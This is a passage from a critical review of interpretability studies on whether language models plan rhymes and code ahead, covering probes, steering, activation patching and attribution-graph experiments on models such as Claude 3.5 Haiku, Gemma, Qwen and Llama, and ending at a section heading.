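Within the couplets, probes at the last word and at the newline did much better than probes in the second line. The last-word probes were most accurate in the early layers, as expected if those layers mainly represent the word just read. To compare models, Ma and Rui subtracted the accuracy at the first generated token from the accuracy at the newline, and took the largest difference across layers. In Gemma-3, this gap grew from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. For Qwen3 and Llama-3 models of up to 8 billion parameters, the 95 per cent confidence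 intervals for the gap included zero. The largest model in each family had a gap clearly above zero.

The result for the smallest Gemma model is weaker than it looks, because with 200 test couplets and accuracies near one half, the margin of error on the gap between two probes is about 0.10. Choosing the layer with the largest gap also tends to pick one where chance increased it. These two effects are too small to explain a gap of 0.38. For the smaller Qwen and Llama models, a gap near zero shows only that the newline had no measurable advantage over the next position. The newline may still have carried information about the rhyme.

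The probes also had to learn many weights from few examples. Gemma-3 27B has 5,376 activations at each position and layer and a vocabulary of 262,208 tokens, so a probe covering the whole vocabulary has about 1.4 billion weights. Testing on new couplets guards against memorising couplets, but a probe can still learn that lines ending in "fright" are usually followed by lines ending in "night". A stricter split would put all couplets whose first lines end in "fright" in the same set, either training or test.

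Ma and Rui acknowledge that the newline might simply collect information about the preceding word through attention, without the model using it later. When they replaced activations at the newline, the rhyme clearly followed the change in only one model, Gemma-3 27B.

### The sound is already in the first line

A rhyme probe may succeed by using information that the first line supplies directly. If the line ends in "grab it", a representation of those sounds is enough to narrow the possible endings to words such as *rabbit* and *habit*. The probe can then learn which of these the model usually chooses, even if the model has not yet chosen one. The example below uses invented numbers to show how baselines might reveal this.

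| Prediction based on | Exact word correct | Rhyme family correct |
|---|---|---|
| The most common ending | 5% | 12% |
| The last word of the first line | 30% | 90% |
| The whole first line | 38% | 91% |
| Activations at the newline | 40% | 92% |

The probe does much better than always guessing the most common ending. But a predictor given only the last word of the first line predicts the rhyme family almost as well as the probe, and one given the whole line nearly matches it on the exact word too.

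The probe could be made to distinguish between words that rhyme with each other. For instance, the first lines could all end in "grab it", with some leading the model to write "rabbit" and others "habit". A probe that predicts which word the model will write must be using more than the final sound. But it might be using the topic, since a line about a carrot already suggests rabbits. Even a probe that beats every simple baseline could be reading information that the model never uses.

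### Attributes of a whole answer

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) claimed in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* that models plan parts of an answer as soon as they have read the prompt. They trained small neural networks on the prompt's activations to predict six attributes of the answer: its length, the number of steps in a mathematical solution, the animal introduced into a story, the option chosen after an explanation, whether a multiple-choice answer was correct, and whether the model's verdict on a statement matched the facts.

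The researchers tested four base models, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and their tuned versions. For the four categorical attributes, the probes did better than random guessing. For length and number of steps, their predictions correlated with the actual values. The probes also worked, though less accurately, on questions from a dataset not used in training.

Random guessing is a weak baseline. A question about why oceans matter calls for a longer answer than a request for a date, and a difficult medical question is more likely to get a wrong answer. A probe that detects the type of question can therefore predict attributes such as length and correctness even if the model has planned nothing. Dong and colleagues always had the models choose the most likely next token, so the prompt alone determined each model's answer. They also say that their experiments don't establish whether the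 representations influence the answer.

Tuned models gave better results than base models, especially for length and number of steps. This doesn't necessarily mean that tuning increases planning, because the tuned models got direct instructions while the base models got worked examples to continue. Tuned models also write more predictable text, so the length of their answers should be easier to predict from the questions alone.

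Dong and colleagues applied probes at different points in an answer and found that accuracy started high, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end. They interpret this as an overall plan, followed by more local word choice and then a clearer plan. A simpler explanation is that the probes had the most training data from near the beginning and the end, because they were trained on activations from the end of the prompt and from a few tokens before the answer revealed the attribute.

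Hanna and Ameisen repeated the animal experiment and tested whether the models used the information. They gave models the first sentence of a children's story and asked for one more sentence introducing an animal. A probe at the last token of the prompt predicted which of the four most common animals would appear. For Llama-3 8B, the probe's F1 score (which combines precision and recall, where 1 is perfect) was between 0.6 and 0.7 at every layer except the first. The 8B and 32B Qwen-3 models scored nearly 0.6, and the other Qwen-3 models scored below 0.5.

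The researchers then paired prompts that had led to different animals. They replaced all the activations at the last token of one prompt with those from the other (activation patching). If the activations at that token determined the animal, the model should have written the other prompt's animal. Every model tested did so in fewer than 10 per cent of cases, and in most cases the original animal stayed the same. Patching affected Llama-3 8B more often than the Qwen models.

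The result weakens the claim that the probes had found a plan in use, but it doesn't rule out a plan stored elsewhere. The model could still read the story's first sentence from the earlier positions, whose activations the researchers had left unchanged. It could also have worked out the animal again when it had to name it. The words before the animal were rarely specific to it, which gives Hanna and Ameisen a second reason to doubt that the models planned. For example, one continuation introduced "a small, curious fox", but many other animals could be small and curious.

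### Predictions that improve as the model writes

In *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026) studied how such predictions change while a model is writing. They asked the tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B to guess the heights of random British adults. Each model produced 69 sequences of 60 guesses, with each sequence starting from a different height. They used linear regressions to predict later guesses from activations, and measured success by R², the share of the variation in the guesses that a regression explains.

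R² fell sharply as the target moved further ahead. But at a fixed distance of eight tokens (here, the third guess ahead), R² rose as the sequence grew longer, reaching almost 0.8 for Llama and nearly 1.0 for Qwen.

Yan and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule. If I is the text so far and s a possible continuation, then

P(s | I) ∝ P(I | s) · P(s)

where P(s) represents the model's general expectations and P(I | s) how well the continuation fits the text so far. They argue that a prompt written by a person is somewhat foreign to the model and leaves it uncertain, so its general expectations dominate at first. Its early plan may therefore be a false step, which it later abandons. As the model adds its own text, the context becomes more familiar and the plan settles. This resembles the off-policy objection to borrowed half-lines.

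Repetition could produce the same rise in R². The models always chose the most likely token, and long sequences generated this way often settle into a pattern. If a model has begun to repeat a cycle of heights, its activations will predict the third guess ahead just as they would predict the next terms of 0, 2, 4, 6. An R² near 1.0 for guesses that should be random makes this explanation plausible. The regressions were also very flexible, since they could draw on thousands of activations to fit only 69 sequences, and the researchers describe no test on new sequences.

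In a second experiment, which doesn't depend on probes, the models continued a sequence of 64 numbers drawn from a bell-shaped distribution. The researchers then gave each model 64 numbers it had generated as the new context. With a true mean of 10, Llama's first number averaged −1.9 after the original numbers and 9.4 after its own. But with a true mean of 30, it averaged 29.4 after the original numbers and 33.7 after its own, so the bias grew. For Qwen, none of the seven differences between the two contexts was statistically significant. The experiment gives some support to the idea that self-written context reduces bias, but a less biased first number is not evidence that a model has planned the numbers after it.

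### What success and failure establish

When a probe fails, the model may still have a plan in a form the probe can't extract, or at a position the researcher didn't test. The researcher may also have trained the probe to predict the wrong thing. Hanna and Ameisen found that Qwen-3 models represent a rhyme such as *-ayed* through separate features for its vowel and its final consonant. A probe trained to predict the exact word could fail on such a model even if the model had already selected the rhyme sound. A failure is stronger evidence against planning if the same kind of probe succeeds on information known to be present, such as the last word of the first line, and if the researcher has tried both words and rhyme families at several positions.

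If a probe succeeds on new couplets and beats a good text baseline, the activations at that position contain information about the ending in an easily readable form. This result meets neither condition for planning, because both require the representation to affect what the model writes. But it identifies a position and layer where the researcher can change the activations and see whether the line changes.

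## Changing the planned word and watching the line change

A probe can't show whether a model uses a rhyme that is present in its activations. Researchers can find out by changing the activations while leaving the text alone. If h stands for the activations at one position, a probe estimates

P(ending | h)

and an intervention measures

P(ending | do(h = h′))

where "do" means that the researcher sets the activations to h′ instead of waiting for a text that produces them. If the model doesn't use the position, this probability is the same for every h′. If the ending changes in the direction that h′ predicts, the position plays a causal part in the choice.

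Researchers intervene in two main ways. Steering adds a vector to the activations to push the output in a chosen direction. Activation patching replaces the activations with those from another text, as Hanna and Ameisen did with the animals in children's stories. A null result with either method can mislead, because a model may hold the same information in several places, and changing one copy leaves the others intact. A positive result can also mislead, because a strong push may create activations that no ordinary text would produce. The model's response may then show only what it can do with an inserted plan.

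### "Rabbit" and "habit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The best-known intervention on verse used the carrot couplet. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, which Anthropic released in October 2024. Single neurons in such a model usually take part in many unrelated computations, so the researchers trained a transcoder, the kind of auxiliary network that Hanna and Ameisen used on "a" and "an". This one covered all the model's layers and had 30 million features. The researchers labelled a feature "rabbit", for example, after looking at the texts in which it was active.

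They then ran the couplet through a copy of the model in which features replaced neurons. The copy used the original model's attention patterns and included a correction for what the features did not reproduce. In this copy, they could calculate how much each active feature raised or lowered the others and the final output. They dropped the weak connections, grouped similar features by hand, and drew the rest as a diagram called an attribution graph. Since the graph describes the copy, it is only a hypothesis about Claude itself. To test it, they suppressed or strengthened groups of features in the original model and recorded what it wrote.

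Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), a plain-language account of the work, reports that the researchers had set out to show that the model didn't plan ahead. An improvising model would have combined the influences of the required sound and the poem's subject at the last word. But when the researchers traced "rabbit" backwards through the graph, they found that much of the influence came from the newline between the two lines. Features for the sound of "grab it" activated features for two candidate words, *rabbit* and *habit*, before the model had written any of the second line. The *rabbit* features then promoted "rabbit" at the end.

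Suppressing the candidate words at the newline, or adding others, strongly changed the probabilities of the last word. The researchers also tried suppressing *rabbit* and *habit* and adding a feature for *green*, taken from another poem, at different positions. This had an effect only at the newline. If the *green* feature simply made the model more likely to mention the colour, adding it later, closer to the last word, should have worked at least as well.

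The researchers traced the word "like" in "His hunger was like a starving rabbit" to see whether the candidate word also affected the middle of the line. The *rabbit* features at the newline activated features for comparisons, which are typically active before phrases such as "like a". When the researchers suppressed *rabbit*, the model wrote "a powerful habit" instead of "like a starving rabbit", changing the phrase from its first word, as backward planning requires.

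They then let the model rewrite whole lines, drawing 500 samples per experiment to estimate how often each ending appeared. They also injected *rabbit* and *green* at the newline in a random sample of 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases. If each word in each poem counts as one case, there were 50 cases and the margin of error is about 13 percentage points.

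Some of the new lines lead naturally to the injected word. After a first line about moonlight, injecting *green* changed "Illuminating the peaceful night" to "Upon the meadow's verdant green". Others are weaker, such as a line about a bot named Claude "who tried to be helpful and green". One of the successes shown for *rabbit* ends in "hare", which suggests that the injected features represent the word's meaning as well as its exact form.

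### How far the Haiku result reaches

The 70 per cent figure measures how often Claude uses a plan that researchers insert, not how often it makes one itself. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. In the other half, the transcoder may have missed the features, or Claude may not have planned.

The researchers say they get satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that their published examples are a biased selection of successes. They present these examples as evidence that a mechanism operates in some contexts. Anthropic adds that the method captures only a fraction of the model's computation, and that understanding the results for a prompt of a few dozen words takes several hours of human work.

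The method also guarantees part of the confirmation. It holds the altered features at their new values up to a chosen layer, so some of the effects on other features before that layer are bound to agree with the graph. The researchers therefore give most weight to changes in the text the model writes. They are right to emphasise this evidence, which is also the easiest for an outsider to judge.

The poem experiments tested Claude 3.5 Haiku, a tuned production model, but not its base version, so they can't show whether the model learned to plan from existing text or during tuning. Outside researchers can't repeat the experiments because Anthropic has not released the model's weights. Maar and colleagues give this as one reason for turning to open models. Another is that training a transcoder of this type takes days on an expensive processor, even for a model of modest size.

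### Steering 23 open models towards another rhyme

Maar and colleagues used a much simpler intervention. They collected 85 training lines for each of their ten rhyme families and recorded the activations at the end of each line. To steer from *-ing* to *-ight*, for example, they calculated

v = 1.5 × (average activations for *-ight* lines − average activations for *-ing* lines)

and added v to the activations of a single token, either the last word of the first line or the newline after it. They applied it at one layer, choosing the layer and position that worked best for each pair of families. The first line itself stayed in the prompt unchanged, and the model wrote the second line without any further interference.

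In most of the 23 models, the new rhyme then appeared about as often as the correct rhyme had appeared without steering. Only the base versions of Gemma 3 1B and Llama 3.2 3B, which rhymed poorly to begin with, fell well short. The words before the rhyme often changed as well. After a first line ending in "wing", Gemma 2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards *-ight*, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

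To measure such changes without relying on examples, the researchers compared the model's next-token probabilities with and without steering at every position in the second line. At position t, the size of the change is

Dₜ = KL(Pₜ ‖ Pₜ,steered)

They counted the positions where Dₜ was greater than 1 and the positions where the most likely token changed. The threshold of 1 is fairly high. If a model is certain of the next word, Dₜ exceeds 1 only when steering reduces that word's probability below 0.37. In one line by Gemma 3 27B, steering changed the most likely word after the opening "Now" from "it" to "all", but Dₜ exceeded 1 only at a comma.

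Larger models generally had more affected positions than smaller ones, and tuned models more than base models. The Gemma 2 base models had unusually high KL values that their other results didn't match. The researchers also recorded how early in the line the first change appeared, which differed much less between model sizes.

These measures need a baseline because even an improvising model would change its prediction at the last word, which is a tenth of the positions in a ten-token line. Only changes before that word count towards backward planning. The researchers also calculated the steered probabilities on lines that the model had written without steering, so at later positions the probabilities are for how the steered model would continue a line it might not have started itself.

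A change in the middle of a line may also come entirely from the subject rather than the rhyme. Lines ending in "night" and "light" tend to share a subject, so the steering vector may represent darkness and brightness as well as a rhyme. "Bathed in a golden" suits the meaning of "light" at least as much as its sound. Even with 17 different endings in a rebuilt training set, averaging can't remove a subject that most of the words share. Applying the same vectors to prose would show how much of the change comes from the subject.

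### Two attention heads in Gemma 2 9B

Maar and colleagues also looked for how the new rhyme reaches the middle of the line. Each attention layer contains many heads, which separately copy information from earlier positions. In the tuned version of Gemma 2 9B, two heads read only from the last word of the first line and the newline. They did so throughout the second line, but usually influenced the next word only towards the end of that line.

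The researchers chose four couplets and, in each, a point where steering had a large effect. Without steering the model, they replaced the output of these two heads with what it would have been under steering. They then compared the raw scores of the steered and unsteered continuations. The share of the effect that the two heads recovered is

(score difference with heads replaced − difference without steering) / (difference with steering − difference without steering)

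For the line ending in "brick", the difference was −2.6 without steering and 5.48 with it, an increase of 8.08. Replacing only the two heads raised the difference to 4.61, an increase of 7.21, or 89 per cent of the increase from steering.

| First line ends in | Without steering | With steering | Effect recovered by two heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| brick | every trick | sun and rain | 89% |
| pain | in vain | quite sick | 59% |
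| wing | where true joy will sing | bathed in golden light | 93% |
| height | day and the night | the ages they sing | 66% |

In the last couplet, the two heads recovered two thirds of the effect, which wasn't enough to reverse the model's preference. Four chosen couplets can't show how general the mechanism is, and it isn't known whether other models rely on so few heads. But the experiment shows that a small part of the network can carry information about a rhyme from the end of one line to the words before the next rhyme. The later layers then turn this information into particular words.

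The same steering method worked on answers to questions. Maar and colleagues paired nouns that need different articles, such as *eye* and *heart*, and steered the model towards one noun while it read a question about the other. In all 23 models, steering shifted the choice between "a" and "an" towards the article the new noun required. The noun changed less reliably on questions that strongly suggested one answer.

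A harder version used questions such as how many keys are left when four out of seven are lost. In that example, one of the better cases, steering Gemma 3 27B towards the answer 1 made it write "is" in 93 per cent of samples and "1" in 58 per cent. Across all the questions, steering changed the number in at most 9 per cent of samples and the verb more often.

### A new plan or a changed cue

Rhyme steering has a serious weakness as evidence of planning, because it can change the last word of a line even in a model that doesn't plan. Suppose a model stores the sound of "wing", writes most of the second line without using it, and retrieves it only when it needs a last word. Changing the stored sound to *-ight* will make this model end the line on "light". The intervention has changed the stored information about the first line, much as if the researcher had retyped the word. The new ending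 is therefore no evidence of backward planning, which has to come from the earlier words in the second line.

Even a helpful change in those words may come from a memorised association, such as the one between "rock" and "ticking". Steering between rhyme families can't rule this out, because it changes the sound that would trigger the association.

The Haiku experiments better separate the planned word from the remembered sound. *Rabbit* and *habit* both rhyme with "grab it", so suppressing *rabbit* leaves the required sound the same. The middle of the line still changed, from "like a starving" to "a powerful", which a change in the remembered sound can't explain. The *green* experiment supports the same conclusion. If *green* had replaced the remembered sound, the line should have ended on a rhyme such as "seen". In most cases it ended on "green" itself, so the injected feature acted as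 the planned final word.

Maar and colleagues tried something similar with Gemma models, using a first line ending in "tight" and steering towards either *light* or *night*, which both rhyme with it. This changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 points in Gemma 3 27B. These effects are weaker than those of steering between rhyme families. They also come from a single first line and concern only the last word. Maar and colleagues suggest that planning for a specific word may develop only in larger models. Smaller models may carry forward a rhyme sound and choose the word late.

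Some evidence suggests that this sound is more than a record of the previous line. Maar and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, another kind of auxiliary network, to break Gemma 2 9B's activations down into features, and found one that is active on words rhyming with "night". In a sample of 100 *-ight* couplets, it was also active on the newline after the first line but not after the second. A plain record of the last sound should appear in both places. The feature seems to be active where a rhyme is still due, which fits forward planning. When the researchers steered along the difference between this feature and one for *-eep*, a couplet that should have rhymed with "weep" took an *-ight* rhyme in 832 of 1,000 samples. However, the model could still be using the information only at the end of the line.

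### Lines that do not lead up to the new rhyme

Hanna and Ameisen tested the words in between more directly, in tuned Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They first used transcoders to trace how the models produced correct rhymes. In the larger models, little happened at the beginning of the second line. Near the end of that line, features that mark the last few words of a line of verse became active. These features directed attention back to the end of the first line, where features for its sound were active, and attention copied the sound into the second line.

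Several interventions supported this description. Strengthening the near-end features early in the line made models larger than 0.6 billion parameters rhyme more than two words sooner than usual, sometimes several times in a row, as in "Beneath the gray lay stray". Suppressing the features reduced those models' rhyme rate to below 20 per cent on couplets that all of them had previously rhymed. Redirecting just five attention heads away from the end of the first line also lowered the rate substantially.

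This mechanism retrieves the rhyme late, much as an improvising model would. To test for planning, the researchers multiplied the original sound features at the end of the first line by −3, then took the sound features from a random couplet with a different rhyme and set them to seven times their usual strength. The models with 8 and 14 billion parameters switched to the new rhyme in about 40 per cent of cases. The largest model ordinarily rhymes around 60 per cent of the time. Hanna and Ameisen count this switching as forward planning.

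The middle of the line changed too. In the 8- and 14-billion-parameter models, the steered line diverged from the original earlier than lines that differed only because of random sampling. In the two smallest models, steering altered the line no more than sampling did.

The researchers then removed the last word from both the original and the steered lines and tested how often the model completed each with the new rhyme. With steering on, it did so about equally often for both. If the earlier words in the steered lines had led up to the new rhyme, the model should have produced it more often after those lines. With steering off, the model still completed the steered lines with the *original* rhyme nearly 60 per cent of the time. It did so almost every time for the original lines, but this comparison is biased because the researchers had used only couplets that rhymed in the first place.

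The first comparison may miss weak planning, because steering supplies the new rhyme when the model chooses the last word, which makes the earlier words matter less. Still, success was only about 40 per cent, so well-prepared lines had plenty of room to do better, and the results for the two larger models leaned slightly that way. Hanna and Ameisen conclude that the models represent the rhyme in advance but don't plan backwards much. Their evidence suggests that steering changes the words in the line without making them lead better to the new ending.

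Hanna and Ameisen found a few exceptions over short distances. In some couplets, a feature for a particular word, such as *night*, became active before "in the night". To see what such features do outside verse, they used them to steer the beginnings of children's stories. In one story, a girl saw a cat and started to follow it. After steering, she "saw a cat in the night". Even in the 14-billion-parameter model, only about 10 per cent of the steered texts contained the word, made sense and had a phrase that prepared for it. Hanna and Ameisen suspect that the features promote short phrases ending in the word. This counts as backward planning by their definition, but it covers only two or three words.

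Planning one word ahead was easier to produce. In Chinese, the noun determines the measure word before it, much as "bread" determines "loaf" in "a loaf of bread". When Hanna and Ameisen swapped the noun features between ten Chinese sentences, the measure word changed as expected in 20 to 52 per cent of cases, generally more often in larger models.

### The newline and the last word

Ma and Rui patched activations to find out which position in the text a model gets the rhyme from. They wrote five pairs of prompts that differed only in the last word of the first line. In one pair, the first prompt began "She felt a sudden sense of fright", and the other replaced "fright" with "fear". The second line began "and hoped that" in both. They ran the "fear" prompt, copied its activations at one position into the "fright" prompt, and let the model finish the line. When the patch worked, the model wrote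 a line that rhymed with "fear", such as "and hoped that someone would appear".

They drew 20 samples for each pair and counted how many used the other prompt's rhyme. The results below are for the largest model in each family, with the activations at the given position replaced in all layers at once.

| Model | Last word of the first line | Newline |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |
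| Llama-3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |

Patching one layer at a time gave the same result. In Gemma-3 27B, the effect of patching the last word fell sharply around layer 30, as the effect of patching the newline rose. The newline effect peaked at layer 33, where 63 per cent of lines took the new rhyme (95 per cent confidence interval, 48 to 78 per cent). None of the other 13 models showed a clear newline effect. Steering with average differences, as Maar and colleagues had done, led to the same conclusion about the three largest models.

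Ma and Rui traced the transfer in Gemma-3 27B to five attention heads, which copy information from the last word to the newline. Changing only that information gave the new rhyme in 57 per cent of samples, about nine tenths of the effect of replacing everything at the newline. Changing randomly chosen heads had no effect. The two heads in Gemma 2 9B instead carry the rhyme from the end of the first line to later words.

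The high numbers for the last word are weak evidence of planning. Copying the activations of "fear" over those of "fright" in an early layer is almost the same as changing the word in the prompt, so the rhyme should change whether or not the model plans. The newline is more interesting because it has no sound of its own, but moving information there isn't necessarily planning, since Gemma could be copying the sound of "fright" to the newline and looking it up only at the end of the second line. A model could also keep the sound at the last word and use it to shape the whole line. Ma and Rui fixed the opening words of the second line and scored only its ending, so their patching experiment tests forward planning at most.

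They also raise the possibility that the newline representation influences the line only when somebody inserts it artificially. Maar and colleagues' attention-blocking experiment partly addresses this. Gemma 3 27B's regeneration score was highest when the model could read both the newline and the last word, so it apparently uses the newline to some extent in ordinary writing, although it can work without it.

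### Improvisation in Gemma 2 2B

Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, gave the carrot line to the tuned version of Gemma 2 2B. It replied "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit". The researchers then looked for planning with a strict test, which they also applied to programming problems. A feature counts as a planning feature only if it passes two checks:

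- **It encodes the later word.** When the researchers translate the feature directly into scores for the model's vocabulary, the later word must be near the top.
- **It influences the words before it.** Subtracting the feature at an earlier position must change the very next word, change at least one other word before the planned one, and remove the planned word from the text.

No feature passed both checks at any point in the line. The researchers examined by hand the features that led to "habit". One group was active on sounds such as "et", and another on expressions of compulsion such as "had to grab" and "must". Features for "habit" itself affected the output only at the last word, and suppressing them earlier did not change the words in between. Nainani and colleagues therefore propose that the model improvised, combining the sound and the idea of compulsion at the end. The wording of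 the line fits this proposal, since "crunchy" suits a carrot and does not prepare for "habit".

The test can miss some kinds of planning. A feature for the sound shared by *rabbit* and *habit* might not have either word among its top scores, in which case it would fail the first check. A plan that affects the third word of the line but not the very next word the model writes would fail the second. The researchers also examined only features that together recovered at least 60 per cent of the model's prediction, so they left part of the computation unsearched. They call improvisation a working hypothesis, which seems about right given that the evidence comes from one couplet.

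### Why the studies disagree

The interventions differ in more than their results.

| Study | Models | First lines | Effect on the ending | Effect on the words before it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lindsey and colleagues | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Carrot couplet and 25 other poems | Injected word in 70% of cases | Changed to suit the new word in the best examples |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1 to 32 billion parameters | 200 | New rhyme about as common as ordinary rhyme | Changed, and gave clues to the new rhyme |
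| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6 to 14 billion | Lines the model had rhymed | New rhyme in about 40% of cases in larger models | Changed, but did not make the new rhyme easier |
| Ma and Rui | 14 models, up to 70 billion | Five pairs | New rhyme from the newline in one model | Not scored |
| Nainani and colleagues | Gemma 2 2B | One | *Habit* features mattered only at the last word | Unchanged |

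Much of the disagreement comes from what each study counts as planning. Maar and colleagues accept a rhyme family as the goal, while Nainani and colleagues require a particular word. A model that carries the sound *-ight* into the next line but chooses between *night* and *light* at the last moment could meet the first standard but not the second. Ma and Rui ask about position, specifically whether the newline carries the rhyme. Even if it doesn't, the model could still be planning from the last word, where Maar and colleagues steered every model.

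The results of Maar and colleagues and of Hanna and Ameisen conflict most sharply, because both groups tested Qwen-3 models and looked at the words before the rhyme. Their measures differ in sensitivity, however. Maar and colleagues' regeneration test, which gave similar rates with and without steering, removes the first line, so even a weak clue to the rhyme in the remaining words raises the score. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and continued steering, so the model already had the new rhyme and a weak clue added little. A model that prepares slightly for its rhymes, mostly in the last few words before them, could produce both results. Links between topic and rhyme could also have raised Maar and colleagues' scores.

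Maar and colleagues could steer both Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B at the newline. Of the models Ma and Rui tested, only Gemma 3 27B showed a newline effect, but they didn't test Gemma 2, so the findings agree where they overlap. Gemma treats the comma and newline at the end of a line as two tokens, whereas Qwen and Llama combine them into one. This may make the newline a more useful place for Gemma to store information. It can't fully explain the effect, because the smaller Gemma 3 models also use two tokens and show no newline effect.

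Steering and planning measures generally rise with model size within a family, but size doesn't account for all the differences between families. Llama-3.1 70B makes no measurable use of the newline, although the smaller Gemma-3 27B does. In Maar and colleagues' experiments, newline steering worked in both the base and the tuned versions of the two Gemma models, so tuning doesn't explain why they differ from Qwen and Llama. Differences in architecture or in the original training text remain possible explanations.

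Nearly all of this work uses too few prompts. Ma and Rui's average of 63 per cent comes from five pairs with individual rates between 40 and 90 per cent, so five other pairs could have given a noticeably different average. Nainani and colleagues used a single couplet, which is even weaker evidence. Even in Claude 3.5 Haiku, about half of the poems showed no features for a planned word, so a researcher who had tested only one of those would have reported that Haiku improvises.

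A stronger experiment on an open model would combine the best parts of these studies. It would use several hundred first lines, each with at least two likely endings for the second line that rhyme with each other, such as *rabbit* and *habit*. The researcher would suppress one ending at the first line's last word or the newline after it, let the model write the second line, and remove that line's final word. A separate base model would then predict the missing word without seeing the first line or the intervention. If it more often predicted the ending that wasn't suppressed, this would show that the model had fitted the rest of the line to that particular word. Because the two endings rhyme, a changed memory of the first line's sound could not explain the result.

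## Comparing a base model with its tuned version

Running the same tests on a base model and its tuned version can show what tuning changes. Tuned models usually rhyme better, but this doesn't prove that they plan more, because better rhyming has at least four possible explanations.

### Four explanations for better rhymes

Tuning may have added planning. If so, the tuned model would compute something, such as a suitable rhyme word at the end of the first line, that the base model doesn't compute, or computes later or less reliably.

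Alternatively, as the second LessWrong commenter proposed, both versions may plan equally well, but tuning may have increased the plan's effect on the output. The base model would then represent *rabbit* just as clearly at the end of the first line, but that representation would have less effect on the words it writes.

The base model may also form several plans and choose badly among them. It might prepare for *rabbit* and *habit* at once and write a line that suits neither, or choose a rhyme that doesn't fit the subject. Tuning would then improve how the model chooses among its plans.

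The simplest possibility is that the tuned model abandons fewer couplets, and so completes more rhymes, even though it writes verse just as the base model does.

All four could be partly true, but they predict different results.

| Main effect of tuning | Rhyme score, counting only words that end the line | Regeneration score above its control, for lines that stay in verse | Rhyme representation at the end of the first line | Effect of putting the tuned model's first-line activations into the base model |
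|---|---|---|---|---|
| More planning | Higher | Higher | Stronger or earlier | Better lines |
| More weight on the same plan | Higher | Higher | About the same | Little change |
| Better choice among plans | Higher | Higher | Different candidates | Better lines |
| Fewer departures from the task | Same | Same | Same | Little change |

The two output scores can identify only fewer departures from the task. Distinguishing the other explanations requires access to the models' activations.

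### Rhyme scores before and after tuning

Maar and colleagues made the broadest comparison, with 11 pairs of base and tuned models. The tuned versions generally rhymed more often, scored higher on regeneration and showed larger changes in probability under steering. Even the tuned Gemma 3 1B rhymed better than the base Llama and Qwen models, and slightly better than the tuned Qwen3 8B.

The researchers also compared the models' embeddings, the lists of numbers that first represent each token. Rhyming words had about equally similar embeddings in the base and tuned versions, so the improvement probably comes from later processing. The researchers suggest that typical tuning may boost planning.

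That is possible, but their scores don't rule out the other explanations. A base model scores lower when it abandons couplets, and in the regeneration test each model completed its own lines. Some of the probability measures can also rise just because tuning concentrates a model's probabilities.

For example, a base model might give one word a probability of 0.5 and another 0.3, with the rest spread over many rare words. If steering swaps the two probabilities, the KL divergence is about 0.10, far below the researchers' threshold of 1. Raising every probability to the fourth power and rescaling sharpens the model, so the two words have probabilities of about 0.89 and 0.11. The same swap then gives a KL divergence of about 1.6, which exceeds the threshold even though the model's planning hasn't changed. Counting the positions where the most likely word changes avoids this problem, because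 sharpening doesn't affect which word is most likely.

Sharpening could also explain a result from their question-answering experiment. Some questions had two plausible answers, such as "What large mammal is endangered?", which suits both *elephant* and *whale*. Steering towards one answer worked better in tuned models than in base models. If a model's probabilities are sharper, the same amount of steering will change its answers more often. On questions that strongly suggested one answer, the researchers found no clear difference between base and tuned models.

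### Planned and improvised programs

Nainani and colleagues examined the internals of both versions of Gemma 2 2B, using short programming problems from the public MBPP collection. They applied the strict test they had used on the carrot couplet to 60 problems that the tuned version had solved. The test gave a clear result for 24 of them, classing the tuned model as planning on 13 and improvising on 11. The researchers then checked how many of the 24 the base model could solve.

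| Tuned model's method | Solved by the tuned model | Solved by the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Planning | 13 of 13 | 7 of 13 |
| Improvisation | 11 of 11 | 11 of 11 |

One problem asks for the *n*-th tetrahedral number, which is the number of balls in a triangular pyramid with *n* layers. The tuned model wrote the correct formula, n(n + 1)(n + 2)/6. The researchers then suppressed features for the "2" in n + 2 when the model was about to open the formula's first bracket. The model wrote a different program, which failed. They concluded that the model had opened the bracket because it was already planning the factor n + 2.

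The base model also had features for "2", but its features for a minus sign led it to the wrong formula, 1 + 2(n − 1). When the researchers suppressed the minus features, it wrote the correct formula. The base model already had the information it needed, so this is good evidence that tuning can improve the choice among plans.

In another problem, the task is to form the largest possible number from a list of digits. The tuned model prepared to sort the digits. The base model instead prepared to use the function "max", never sorted the digits, and failed. Suppressing the tuned model's sorting features caused the same failure. Nainani and colleagues conclude that tuning refines planning rather than creating it. But in this example they found no correct plan in the base model, so tuning seems to have added one.

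The difference between planned and improvised problems is unlikely to be due to chance. If the base model's six failures had fallen at random among the 24 problems, all six would have been on planned problems only 1.3 per cent of the time. But the size of the difference is very uncertain because there were only 13 planned problems. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the base model's success rate on them runs from about 29 to 77 per cent.

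The tuned model scored perfectly because the researchers used only problems it had solved. The base model could at best match it, and any problems that only the base model could solve were left out. The results therefore don't show how much tuning improved programming overall.

The selection applied equally to planned and improvised problems, so it doesn't explain the difference between them, but difficulty might. A program that needs a formula with three factors gives a model more chances to fail than one that needs a single familiar expression, whether or not the model plans. A fairer comparison would match the two groups for difficulty, measured for example by how often an unrelated model of similar size solves each problem.

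Some of the planning labels are also doubtful. In the tetrahedral problem, the earliest feature that passed the test was active in the first layer at the word "find", near the beginning of the request. The model had not yet processed the words specifying what to find, and a transformer of this kind can't use later text, so the feature wasn't a plan for n + 2 there. Other features in the same group may have been part of a real plan, but the test evidently accepts some that weren't.

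### Base models choosing between "is" and "are"

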